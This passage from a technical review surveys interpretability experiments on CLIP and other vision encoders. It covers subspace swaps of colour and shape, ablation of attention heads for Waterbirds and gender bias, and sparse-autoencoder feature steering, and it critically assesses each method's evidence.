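The methods also treated an object's four tokens differently. Sums and averages gave each token its own vector, while the drawn vectors were the same for all four. This probably isn't why the drawn vectors failed, because the researchers got broadly similar results when they repeated the test on the CLIP version with 32-pixel patches, where each object occupies a single token.

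### Other encoders and unseen combinations

Lepori and colleagues ran the same experiments on four other pretrained vision transformers and on one that started from random weights. DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels. MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, and the ImageNet model learned to classify labelled photographs. DINOv2's swap results resembled CLIP's, and the researchers describe its object representations as highly disentangled. The other four models separated colour and shape less clearly.

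Training on captions is therefore not necessary for this kind of separation. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far more images (400 million and 142 million) than the ImageNet model (14.2 million) or DINO and MAE (1.28 million). Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining may matter more than the objective. This remains a conjecture because the comparison covers so few models, which also differ in their objectives and data.

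To find out whether separation helps a model generalise, the researchers fine-tuned all six models again, on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. The models therefore saw 32 of the 256 combinations. The researchers then tested them on the other combinations, whose colours and shapes had each appeared in training.

| Pretraining | Colour and shape swaps | Same-different task, unseen combinations | Pairs task, unseen combinations |
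|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Clear success in early layers | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | Clear success in early layers | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | Weaker | 95.7% | 84.0% |
| MAE | Weaker | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| DINO | Weaker | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| None | Weaker | 76.0% | 50.0% |

For each model, the researchers took the best swap accuracy at any layer for colour and for shape, averaged the two, and plotted the average against the model's accuracy on three kinds of test image: familiar combinations, unseen combinations, and entirely new shapes and colours. Models with higher swap accuracy did better on all three. They give no correlation coefficient in the text. There are six data points for the same-different task and five for the pairs task, where they left out the model without pretraining because it performed at chance.

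The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A swap counts as a success only if the model then gives the right answer, so a model that often gets ordinary images wrong can't score highly on swaps either. Some swap images also contained combinations absent from fine-tuning, and a model that gets those wrong will fail the swap test even if the edit is perfect. Swap accuracy thus partly measures the generalisation it is supposed to explain, and Lepori and colleagues themselves say that the link to unseen combinations is not very surprising. More pretraining could also raise both scores without one causing the other.

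### Building the separation in

Imposing separation during training tests more directly whether it helps. Lepori and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on the 32 combinations with an added disentanglement loss. At layer 3, one probe was trained to predict an object's shape from the first 384 coordinates of its tokens, and another to predict its colour from the remaining 384. Unlike with ordinary probes, training also adjusted the model's weights to make the probes succeed.

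For comparison, the researchers used a pipeline loss that doesn't involve colour or shape. It encourages some attention heads to attend within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between the two objects in layers 6 and 7, roughly as in fine-tuned CLIP. For the pairs task, it also encourages attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9.

| Added objective | Same-different: test images | Same-different: unseen combinations | Pairs task: test images | Pairs task: unseen combinations |
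|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Disentanglement loss | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Pipeline loss | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | not reported | 94.1% | 77.4% |

On the same-different task, the disentanglement loss raised accuracy on unseen combinations by 10 percentage points. The pipeline loss raised it by 16 points, so a model can learn to handle new combinations without being explicitly trained to keep colour and shape apart. The disentanglement loss mattered more on the pairs task, where the pipeline loss alone left the model at chance. Adding the disentanglement loss raised accuracy above 90% on familiar combinations.

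These runs are causal evidence, unlike the correlation, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. But the disentanglement loss rewards making shape decodable from one half of the coordinates and does nothing to keep shape out of the other half, so a model could satisfy it and still fail a swap test. The results also come from models trained from scratch on small datasets, and CLIP reached 98.5% on unseen combinations without either loss.

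### From fine-tuned CLIP to CLIP as released

The swaps are good evidence that a CLIP encoder can hold colour and shape in separate parts of an object's tokens, and that later layers use those parts. It is unclear whether CLIP does this before fine-tuning, because the same-different task rewards a model for comparing colours and shapes, and 200 passes through the training images may have created or sharpened the subspaces that DAS found.

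The comparison with other encoders suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain how clearly CLIP separates colour and shape. MAE reached 98.0% on the same-different task when trained on all 256 combinations, nearly as high as CLIP, but its colour and shape swaps worked less well. A model can therefore learn the task without separating the two properties as clearly as CLIP does, and something in CLIP's pretraining probably helps. The released model may already separate them, or it may only have features that make the separation easy to learn during fine-tuning.

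Another difference is that the fine-tuned model judges whether two objects match, while released CLIP scores an image against a caption. That score depends on the class token, but the swaps edited patch tokens. Even if released CLIP's patch tokens keep colour and shape separate in the early layers, the class token could still combine them.

The images also limit the conclusion. Each object is a flat patch of one colour with a sharp outline and nothing behind it. The photorealistic test measured the model's accuracy and attention patterns but did not swap colour or shape. Shape also stands in for the kind of object, but an encoder recognises a car by its wheels, windows and surroundings as well as its outline. Some of these features come with typical colours and materials, so separating the colour of a cross from its outline may be much easier than separating "red" from "car".

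A literature search up to October 2026 found no study that applies DAS to CLIP as released. The closest is *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024), which trains CLIP to score texts that can replace an image for blind readers above texts that merely accompany it. It uses swaps as a training signal, adjusting CLIP's weights and the rotation together until swapping a 256-dimensional subspace changes the score as intended. This builds a separable property into the model, whereas ordinary DAS looks for one that is already there. Both runs in a swap use the same image with different texts, so the property lies on the text side. It is also unrelated to colour or objects.

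*Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a student project by Bunnapradist, applied DAS to colour and shape in a fine-tuned convolutional network rather than CLIP. The network sorted images into three invented classes, each with its own background colour and pair of shapes. Swaps succeeded in 95% of cases for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape. Because each property helped identify the class, these percentages mainly show how much the network relied on each one, not whether editing one left the others intact.

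Other recent work also edits encoders without fine-tuning them, but by different methods and mostly at the output. *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations* (2026) reports that a learned transformation of frozen CLIP embeddings picks out a small subspace for each attribute, and that searching for images by that attribute works well inside the subspace and collapses outside it. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) shifts CLIP's embedding along directions such as red to blue, and counts the edit as successful if the result lies closer to the target prompt than to the original one. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) works with SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP trained with a different loss. It rotates the features to exchange red and blue, then uses a separate network to turn the edited features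 back into an image. Because this edit recolours the whole picture, it doesn't test whether one object's colour can change by itself.

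## Removing or replacing attention heads that seem to carry one property

The swaps by Lepori and colleagues changed patch tokens in a CLIP model that they had fine-tuned. Other researchers edit CLIP's attention heads without fine-tuning the model. If one head handled colour and another handled shape, removing the first should stop CLIP from telling red from blue but leave its answers about shape unchanged. Most of these experiments use OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on the public dataset LAION-2B.

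### The embedding as a sum over layers, heads and patches

These edits use the sum by Gandelsman and colleagues that the introduction described, with each head's term now split further by token:

embedding = P z₀ + Σ c(l, h, i) + Σ P m(l)

Here z₀ is the starting value of the class token, P is the final linear map, and m(l) is what the small network in layer l adds. The middle sum runs over all layers l, heads h and tokens i. Its terms are what each head takes from each token and adds to the class token:

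c(l, h, i) = P · a(l, h, i) · W(l, h) · z(l − 1, i)

Here a(l, h, i) is the head's attention to token i, z(l − 1, i) is that token's vector as it enters the layer, and the matrix W(l, h) determines what the head copies from it. Summing the terms for one head over all tokens gives the head's contribution, c(l, h), and summing them for one token over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one patch. Gandelsman and colleagues take the scale for the rescaling step before P from the unedited run and fold it into P.

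Mean ablation replaces one term of the sum with its average over many images:

embedding_new = embedding − c(l, h) + average of c(l, h)

The dot product with a caption's vector t then changes by −(c(l, h) − average) · t. Suppose a head adds 0.03 to the dot product with "red" for red images and subtracts 0.03 for blue ones, and the images are half red and half blue. Its average contribution to this dot product is zero, so after the ablation it adds zero for both colours. The reason for using the average instead of zero is that it keeps any constant amount the head adds for every image.

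Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average across images, to find which layers matter. In the Large model, ablating all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Ablating all but the last four attention layers also made little difference, but ablating those four reduced accuracy drastically. They therefore studied the 64 heads in layers 20 to 23, counting from 0.

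### Labelling heads with text

The contributions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so one can describe a head in words. The method, called TextSpan, treats each head separately:

1. Record the head's contribution to the embedding for many images.
2. Encode 3,498 short descriptions, such as "Image with a red color", with CLIP's text encoder. ChatGPT generated the descriptions.
3. Pick the description along whose direction the head's contribution varies most from image to image.
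4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, and return to step 3.

Sixty text descriptions per head capture most of what the late heads do. When the researchers replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto its 60 text directions, and everything else in the embedding with its average, accuracy was still 72.8%.

Some heads have strikingly uniform labels, as these examples from the Large model show:

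| What the top five descriptions concern | Heads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Layer 21: heads 0 and 9; layer 22: heads 10 and 11 | "Image with a pink color", "A charcoal gray color" |
| Shape | Layer 22: head 1 | "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Location | Layer 21: head 11; layer 22: heads 2 and 13 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Urban subway station" |
| No single property | Layer 21: head 4 | "An image with dogs", "A photo with the letter R" |

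A head's label describes what varies in its output, so it is closer to a probe result than to an intervention. Gandelsman and colleagues used the colour heads to search for images with similar colours, and the results looked right, but they didn't report removing those heads to see whether CLIP could still name colours or shapes. The heads they removed because of their labels were the location heads.

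### Birds and backgrounds

Gandelsman and colleagues tested this edit on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. CLIP has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, but it often relies on the background instead of the bird. The researchers read the heads' text labels and mean-ablated every head that concerned geography or the kind of place. They intended to reduce the background's influence while leaving CLIP able to recognise the bird.

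| Bird and background (Large model) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| All images | 73.1% | 84.2% |

Accuracy on the worst group, landbirds on water, rose by 25 percentage points, while accuracy on birds with matching backgrounds barely fell. For comparison, the researchers ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result, which was 57.7% on the worst group. The choice of heads therefore mattered, although the best random choice still raised accuracy by 10 points.

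After the edit, the background still had about half of its influence. Moving a landbird from land to water lowered accuracy by 47 points before the edit and by 22 points afterwards. For waterbirds, the wrong background lowered accuracy by 27 points before the edit and by 14 afterwards.

The edit worked less well in the other two models. In the Base model, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, but accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by 6 points. In a larger model called Huge, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.2% to 43.3%, while accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by 8 points.

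Waterbirds tests whether an edit can separate an object from its surroundings, which is a different problem from separating an object from its attributes. The bird and the background occupy mostly different patches, so a head can carry one without the other by attending to only one part of the picture. The colour and shape of a car come from the same patches, so attending to a different region doesn't separate them. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that removing a head could delete "red" while keeping "car".

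It is also unclear what the edit has to remove to succeed. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose heads by comparing CLIP's mistakes with its correct answers on birds over the wrong background. For each image, they found the head that contributed most to the score difference between the two classes. They classed heads found more often in the mistakes as misleading and those found more often in the correct answers as useful. They then mean-ablated the misleading heads and doubled the part of each useful head's contribution that lay along text directions distinguishing the two kinds of bird.

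This raised worst-group accuracy in the Large model from 44.5% to 74.6%, compared with 61.8% from ablating the heads chosen with TextSpan. More of the gain came from the doubling than from the ablation.

Yeo and colleagues then asked the model to name the background instead of the bird, and found that different heads were behind its correct answers. Ablating these heads made the model much worse at naming backgrounds than ablating the misleading heads did. Ablating the misleading heads also reduced accuracy only slightly when the model had to name the bird and the background together. The researchers conclude that the misleading heads carry the association between water and waterbirds, while other heads carry the background itself. An edit can therefore improve the Waterbirds score without removing the information about the background.

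Deleting location heads also lowered accuracy on the hard images in CounterAnimal, a dataset of animal photographs in which the background makes some images harder for CLIP than others. Ablating the TextSpan heads lowered the Large model's accuracy on these images from 66.1% to 62.5%, and the Base and Huge models lost accuracy too. The edit by Yeo and colleagues raised accuracy in all three models by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Other researchers have used Waterbirds to test edits to sparse features (see "Editing single neurons and sparse features").

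### One property in many heads, many properties in one head

Judging by their labels, at least four heads deal mainly with colour, which suggests that heads and properties match only loosely. The main finding of *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) is that the components of vision transformers (attention heads and the small networks) often do not match one-to-one with properties such as shape, pattern, colour and texture, because one component can carry several properties and some properties need several components.

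The researchers studied CLIP and five other image encoders, including DINO and DINOv2. Those five have no text encoder, so they trained linear maps to project each component's contribution into CLIP's space. A penalty kept the maps close to rotations, so that a component that mostly varied with shape would still do so after the mapping.

Instead of giving each component one label, they gave every pair of component and property a score:

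1. Describe the property by a few examples. For colour they used blue, green, red, yellow, black and white.
2. Encode the examples as text vectors and take the subspace that these vectors span.
3. Project both the component's contribution and the whole embedding onto that subspace, for every image in a large set.
4. Compute the correlation between the two projections over the images.

A high score means the component's colour content rises and falls with that of the whole embedding. To check the scores, Balasubramanian and colleagues also ranked the components by how well each one's similarity to a text such as "red color" tracked the similarity of CLIP's own embedding to that text. This ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking by score, with average rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.85 depending on the model. Like a probe, the score measures correlation, so a component could score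 high on colour because the photographs it responds to tend to have typical colours.

The strongest evidence that properties are spread across components comes from encoders other than CLIP. Many components carried the same property, particularly in encoders trained on ImageNet. In two large encoders, Swin and MaxViT, no single component responded strongly to any property, but combinations of components encoded properties well. Ablating whole layers gave similar evidence. When the researchers averaged out layers one by one, starting from the last, CLIP and DINOv2 lost all their accuracy after a few layers, while the encoders trained on ImageNet kept some until more than half their layers had been averaged out. CLIP thus seems to concentrate its output in fewer layers, which may explain why its heads are easier to label.

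Their retrieval examples involve attributes and objects more directly than Waterbirds does. They selected components that scored much higher on one property than on any other, and used them to search for images similar to one of a leopard-print handbag. The pattern components returned leopards, so they had apparently kept information about the print but not the bag. The fabric components returned other bags of a similar glossy material. But the published examples come from DINO, DeiT and Swin rather than CLIP, the researchers tuned the number of components for each image, and they did not change any model's answers.

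Their only edit aimed at one property was again on Waterbirds. They rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds, and averaged out the ten components that scored high for location and low for birds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, and the average over the four groups rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. Gandelsman and colleagues got about the same improvement using manual labels. An edit can therefore be useful even if individual heads have several roles, as long as the edited heads together carry more of the unwanted property than of the wanted one.

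### Editing parts of a head

If a head carries several properties, the obvious response is to edit less than a head. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, did this for the convolutional version of CLIP. There the embedding is not a simple sum over layers, because the network applies a non-linear function after each addition. The last step, however, is an attention layer whose heads gather the outputs of the final convolutional neurons into the embedding. The researchers split that step into pairs of one neuron and one head:

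r(n, h) = [Σ a(h, i) · z(i, n)] · w(n, h)

The sum runs over the image locations i, z(i, n) is the activation of neuron n there, and w(n, h) is the vector that head h writes for that neuron. The bracket is a single number and w(n, h) is the same for every image, so each neuron-head pair can only move the embedding along one line. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contribution with its value along one direction, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered accuracy to 66.9%, because a neuron acts through all the heads.

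The ablation replaced the 80% of neuron-head pairs with the smallest contributions with their average values, which lowered accuracy by about 5%. It was meant to show that few pairs matter, so it didn't target any particular property, and the only effect measured was the loss of accuracy. Many pairs still respond to several unrelated things. One of the clearest pairs, which combines a butterfly neuron with head 21, responds most to butterflies on clothing. This pair seems to represent a combination, which is evidence against a neat split between attributes and objects.

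In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) split the vision transformer's heads using their weights, without running any images. They used singular value decomposition to write a head's matrix W as a sum of simple operations. Each operation takes the incoming token's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and writes the result along one output direction. Each head in the Large model has 64 of these operations, so the last four layers have 4,096. The researchers described every output direction as a mixture of a few text concepts. For example, the mixture for the strongest direction in head 8 of layer 23 includes "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

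The edit sets selected singular values to zero. For Waterbirds, a language model picked the directions whose concepts concerned backgrounds.

| Edit to the Large model | All images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Set whole location heads to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove background directions | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The finer edit did slightly better than zeroing whole heads. But Gandelsman and colleagues started from almost the same point and reached 72.9% on the worst group by replacing whole heads with their average values, so the finer edit's advantage may depend on using zero as the replacement.

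Gentile and colleagues also tested suppressing directions related to nudity and violence. The goal was for a search with a harmless caption or image to still find its match, and for a search with a harmful one to find the harmless counterpart. The edit changed both kinds of search only slightly. With captions as queries, success on harmless searches fell from 75.1% to 74.5%, and success on harmful ones rose from 29.3% to 29.5%. With images as queries, success on harmful searches rose more, from 38.9% to 40.4%. In a third edit, the researchers strengthened the directions related to a dataset's classes and weakened the rest, which improved accuracy on flowers, aircraft and textures by between 0.3 and 1 point.

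### Gender and occupation

Studies of social bias come closer to testing whether CLIP keeps attributes and objects separate, because gender is a property of the person rather than the background. In these studies, occupation takes the place of the object, and the aim is to stop gender from influencing which occupation CLIP predicts.

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. Before any edit, the Large model labelled 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. The researchers looked for heads whose average contribution for an occupation pointed towards a text vector for a gender, and mean-ablated the four they selected. They measured the link between gender and predicted occupation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly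 linked). After the ablation, V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points from 64.3%. Ablating random heads from the same layers didn't produce this effect.

The side effects were thus harmless, but the intended change was only about 5% of the original link. The researchers also chose their selection thresholds using the same measure on the same images, which they acknowledge risks circularity. The same procedure gave weaker and less consistent results for age, which suggests that more of the model carries information about age. The researchers add that removing a head tied to one group can create a new bias by pushing predictions towards another group.

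Yeo and colleagues got larger effects on computer-generated pictures of men and women at work. In the ten most affected occupations, the Large model's accuracy differed between the genders by 55 points on average. Their combination of ablation and strengthening reduced this to 18 points, while ablating heads chosen with TextSpan reduced it to 43. Unlike with birds, the heads that carried gender were the same ones that carried the association between gender and occupation. They suggest this may be because a background fills much of the picture, whereas gender belongs to the person and takes up less of it. If so, colour and material should behave more like gender than like a background.

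A third kind of edit replaces a head's output instead of neutralising it. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) identifies heads that encode demographic information and overwrites their activations at the class token with either a prototype for a demographic group or zeros. The aim is to reduce gender and ethnicity bias in image search and classification. The abstract reports significant reductions without harm to performance, but gives no figures.

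Overwriting with a prototype resembles a swap, because it gives the head a definite new value. A prototype that averages many images of one group, however, also wipes out whatever else the head would have contributed for the image at hand. Copying from a single source image would come closer to the colour swaps described earlier. Because the embedding is a sum, the formula is simple:

embedding_new = embedding_base + Σ [c_source(l, h) − c_base(l, h)]

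The sum would be over the colour heads. The experiment would test whether an image of a red cube matches "blue cube" after the outputs of those heads are replaced with their outputs for an image of a blue sphere. None of these studies reports this experiment.

### Direct contributions only

All the edits that replace a term in the sum are limited because the sum contains only what a head adds directly to the class token, as Gandelsman and colleagues and Balasubramanian and colleagues both acknowledge. A head in layer 21 also writes to the patch tokens, and heads in layers 22 and 23 can later copy that information into the class token. The information is then counted in the later heads' terms.

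Suppose a head in layer 21 adds a colour signal of 1 directly to the class token, and later heads that read its output add another 0.5. Removing the head's term from the sum leaves 0.5. Switching the head off during the run would leave nothing, if the later heads had no other source of the signal. Ablating a term therefore shows what that part of the embedding contributes to CLIP's score, but not where the network computes the colour. So the early layers can have almost no direct effect here, even though swapping colour in the early layers of fine-tuned CLIP changed its answers. Zeroing singular values, by contrast, changes the head's weights, so its effect can spread to later layers.

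The other weakness is that replacing a head's output with its average removes both colour and shape, even if the head writes them along separate directions. In that case, a drop in shape accuracy after removing a "colour head" wouldn't show that CLIP mixes colour with shape. Singular vectors only partly solve this, because they have to be perpendicular to each other. If a head writes colour and shape along directions that aren't perpendicular, at least one of its singular vectors will mix the two.

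## Editing single neurons and sparse features

Editing units smaller than attention heads might make it easier to change one property without changing others. If one neuron represented red and another represented cubes, changing the first neuron's activation would edit the color and leave the shape alone. CLIP's neurons rarely separate properties this way, and much recent research instead edits "sparse features", which are directions that a second network learns from CLIP's activations.

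### Neurons that respond to several properties

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for selective neurons in the Large version of CLIP as released. They made 500 images, each with one to five objects, from five shapes, six colours and five positions. They recorded the 1,024 outputs of the small network in each of the 24 layers, and counted these 24,576 values as neurons. (The hidden units that usually go by that name are a different set.)

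For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 properties appeared. Dividing each count by the total gives 16 shares, a₁ to a₁₆, and the entropy of the shares measures selectivity:

entropy = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

Entropy is low when a few properties dominate, and reaches its maximum of 2.77 when all 16 are equally common.

Many of the most selective neurons still responded to several properties. Neuron 563 in layer 16 responded to circles, squares, pink and red. Neuron 447 in layer 22 responded to circles, pentagons and the middle position. Setting neuron 563 to zero would therefore change how CLIP represents both colour and shape.

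Picking the neurons with the lowest entropy favours those that respond to combinations of properties over those that respond to a single colour. Suppose each image holds one object. For a neuron that responds to anything red, red makes up a third of the count and the rest is spread evenly over five shapes and five positions, so its entropy is 2.17. For a neuron that responds only to red squares in the centre, red, square and centre each make up a third of the count, so its entropy is 1.10.

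The researchers also tested whether overlap between properties is associated with poor separation in the embedding. For each pair of properties, they added the two shares over the 1,000 neurons with the lowest entropy. Pairs with a higher total tended to lie closer together in the embedding, and a simple classifier confused them more often, though the researchers call the correlation weak. They changed no activations and leave the causal link to future work. Their total is a poor measure of overlap because 500 neurons that respond only to red and 500 that respond only to squares would give the same total as 1,000 neurons that respond equally to both.

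### How a sparse autoencoder divides an activation

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h = Σ fⱼ(h) nⱼ + b + ε(h)

Here nⱼ is the unit direction of feature j, and fⱼ(h) is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any one input. The vector b is constant, and ε(h) is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the sum misses. Training makes the error small while limiting the number of active features, either by penalising the total of the activations or by keeping only the k largest. It uses no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what a feature means, usually from the images that activate it most.

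In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders separately for each layer, using the tokens of the Base version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches. Each token holds 768 numbers, and each autoencoder has a dictionary of 49,152 features. Most of the training used ImageNet photographs.

To edit feature j, one gives it a new activation s:

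h_new = h + (s − fⱼ(h)) nⱼ

Setting s to zero removes the feature, and a value above or below fⱼ(h) raises or lowers it.

This formula keeps the reconstruction error ε(h). If only the edited sum were passed on, CLIP would lose ε(h) even when the edit changed no feature. That loss can be large. In one set of autoencoders from Joseph and colleagues, with 64 active features per token, the sum explained between 68% and 83% of the variance, depending on the layer. Keeping the error avoids this loss, but any redness that the dictionary missed stays in the activation, so a removal can be incomplete. Poor reconstruction can also make the features unreliable, so the method in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which strengthens the active features of unmodified CLIP to improve classification, uses the unedited model when the error is too large.

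Sparse training doesn't guarantee separate features for colour and shape. Suppose CLIP represents a red cube as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "red" and "cube". The sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for describing it with two features, but only √2, about 1.41, for a single "red cube" feature along the diagonal. A dictionary of 49,152 features can easily include one for each of the 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, so an autoencoder may learn features for combinations even if CLIP represents colour and shape separately.

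### What one feature can do to CLIP's answer

Joseph and colleagues measured how strongly each feature controls CLIP's output, which they call steerability. They encoded a vocabulary of 5,000 words with CLIP's text encoder and then proceeded as follows:

1. Compare an image's embedding with every word, and convert the results into 5,000 probabilities that add up to 1.
2. Run the image again with the feature set to a fixed value s in all patches.
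3. Square the change in each word's probability, add up the squares, and average over many images.

If the edit splits all the probability equally among n words, the score is about 1/n. The researchers called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an equal split among fewer than about ten words. They set s to 150 because larger values made no further difference.

In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these moved all the probability onto one word, such as "dragon". Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable. The share was similar for neurons, which here means the 768 coordinates of a token, but the dictionary has 64 times as many features. When a quarter of each were sampled, features could steer the output toward about 550 of the 5,000 words, and neurons toward about 50.

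Steerability measures whether editing a feature changes CLIP's output, but not whether the edit leaves everything else in the image's representation unchanged. A feature with a perfect score makes CLIP's output "dragon" for every image, whatever the image shows. The word probabilities also sum to 1, so when "red" rises to 1, "car" has to fall to 0 even if the edit left the information about the car intact. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the score also doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores as high as one that promotes two related words.

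### Blond hair and gender

The test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with gender, hair colour and other properties, does check whether other information survives the edit. CLIP had to classify each person as male or female after an edit meant to stop blond hair from influencing the answer. Gender and hair colour are both attributes of the person, so the test separates one attribute from another rather than an attribute from an object.

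1. Divide the training photographs into blond and not blond.
2. At one layer, select the features whose average activation is higher on the blond photographs by more than a threshold.
3. Set these features to zero, classify the validation photographs, and repeat with other thresholds to find the best.
4. Measure accuracy on separate test photographs, both overall and in the worst of the four groups that gender and hair colour define.

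The researchers used two rules to choose the threshold. The strict rule maximises overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed rule prioritises the worst group and allows a drop of up to 4% in the others. For comparison, they also removed random features and applied the same selection to neurons.

| What they set to zero | Best layer (numbered from 0) | All photographs | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
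| Nothing | – | 92.78% | 77.78% |
| Neurons, strict rule | 0 | 92.78% | 78.89% |
| Blond features, strict rule | 7 | 93.61% | 81.11% |
| Random features, relaxed rule | 9 | 92.92% | 78.89% |
| Neurons, relaxed rule | 1 | 93.47% | 80.56% |
| Blond features, relaxed rule | 9 | 94.72% | 86.67% |

Layer 8 matched layer 7 in worst-group accuracy under the strict rule, and every layer improved at least slightly. Removing random features under that rule never raised worst-group accuracy, so the choice of features mattered.

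The gains come from a small number of photographs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 720 photographs, 180 in each group. If that is the size, the strict edit corrected six photographs in the worst group and made no net difference in the others, while the relaxed edit corrected 16 in the worst group and got two fewer right in the others. The strict result is also the best of 58 combinations of layer and autoencoder on the test photographs, and picking the best of so many tends to overstate the gain.

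The side effects on gender were small, but Joseph and colleagues didn't ask the edited model whether the person was blond, so the cause score for hair colour is unknown. The edit may have removed hair colour, or it may have only weakened its link with gender, much as Yeo and colleagues improved Waterbirds scores without removing the background. Because hair colour and gender are correlated in CelebA, the selected features may also include some that respond to women and are therefore more active on blond photographs. Removing those would change the gender answer directly, though the stable accuracy in the other groups suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

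On Waterbirds, where the background misleads CLIP about the bird, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only slightly under the strict rule, from 22.43% to 24.61% at layer 2. Under the relaxed rule, it reached 36.6% at layer 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that broad properties such as backgrounds mix with others as they pass through the network, so edits to them work better in early layers, while local properties such as blond hair can be easier to separate in later ones.

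Writing "tiger" across a photograph can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. In a third test, the same researchers set 495 last-layer features to zero, which raised accuracy on three collections of such images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. They also measured side effects on unrelated images, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. CLIP's response to writing can therefore be partly separated from its recognition of objects, though writing, like a background, mostly occupies its own part of the picture.

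### Edits seen through an image generator

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) edited the final embedding and showed the result with Kandinsky 2.2, a diffusion model that generates pictures from CLIP embeddings. The embeddings came from a large OpenCLIP model run on 1.4 million ImageNet images, and each holds 1,280 numbers. The dictionary had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 were active on at least one image. The sum of the active features explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings. Pictures made from this sum alone looked worse, so Daujotas added the reconstruction error back after each edit.

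Edits of this kind could change the time of day or the number of subjects, or transfer the subject of one photograph to another. To preview a feature, Daujotas added it to a standard template at 7.5 times its highest activation in the data. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen previews clearly showed the intended change. Google's Gemini model generated a label for each feature, and in another sample of 200, the rater considered 63% of the labels good or great. Gemini was given the preview as well as the images that activate the feature most, so label and preview agree partly because the label was based on the preview.

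A plausible picture is weak evidence that the edit changed only what it was meant to change, because the generator also relies on patterns learned from its training pictures. If an edit to a car's colour also damages the information about its wheels, the generator can still draw wheels, since the cars in its training pictures had them. If an edit deletes the information about a fire engine's colour, the generator must still draw it in some colour, which may well be red. The colour swap in the four-unit code from the introduction produced an activation that fitted three captions equally well. A generator that always draws one intact object could render this activation as a perfect blue cube, which would hide the error.

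Failed edits are just as ambiguous. Editing some features, including ones for text and fine compression artefacts, left Daujotas's template almost unchanged. The edits may not have changed what the embedding represents, or the generator may draw such details poorly. Damage from an edit does sometimes show in the generated picture. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) occasionally got partly or wholly noisy pictures from a different generator after editing features.

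Scoring the edited embedding against captions such as "red car", "blue car" and "blue lorry" would test the edit without using the generator. Daujotas's post reports no such scores.

### Whether a feature's label matches its effect

A feature's label describes the images that activate it, but editing depends on the feature's effect on the output. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the two for all 65,536 features of an autoencoder trained on layer 22 of a Large CLIP model with higher-resolution input.

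They gave each feature the best-fitting label from a list of 1,197 visual concepts, and scored how well the label matched the feature's activations. Then they fed in a blank white image, set the feature to a high value in every token and passed the result to LLaVA, a generative vision-language model. LLaVA had to say in one word what the image showed, and the researchers measured how close in meaning this word was to the label. They split both scores at their averages:

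| | Output close to label | Output far from label |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits activations well | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Label fits activations poorly | 25.03% | 36.26% |

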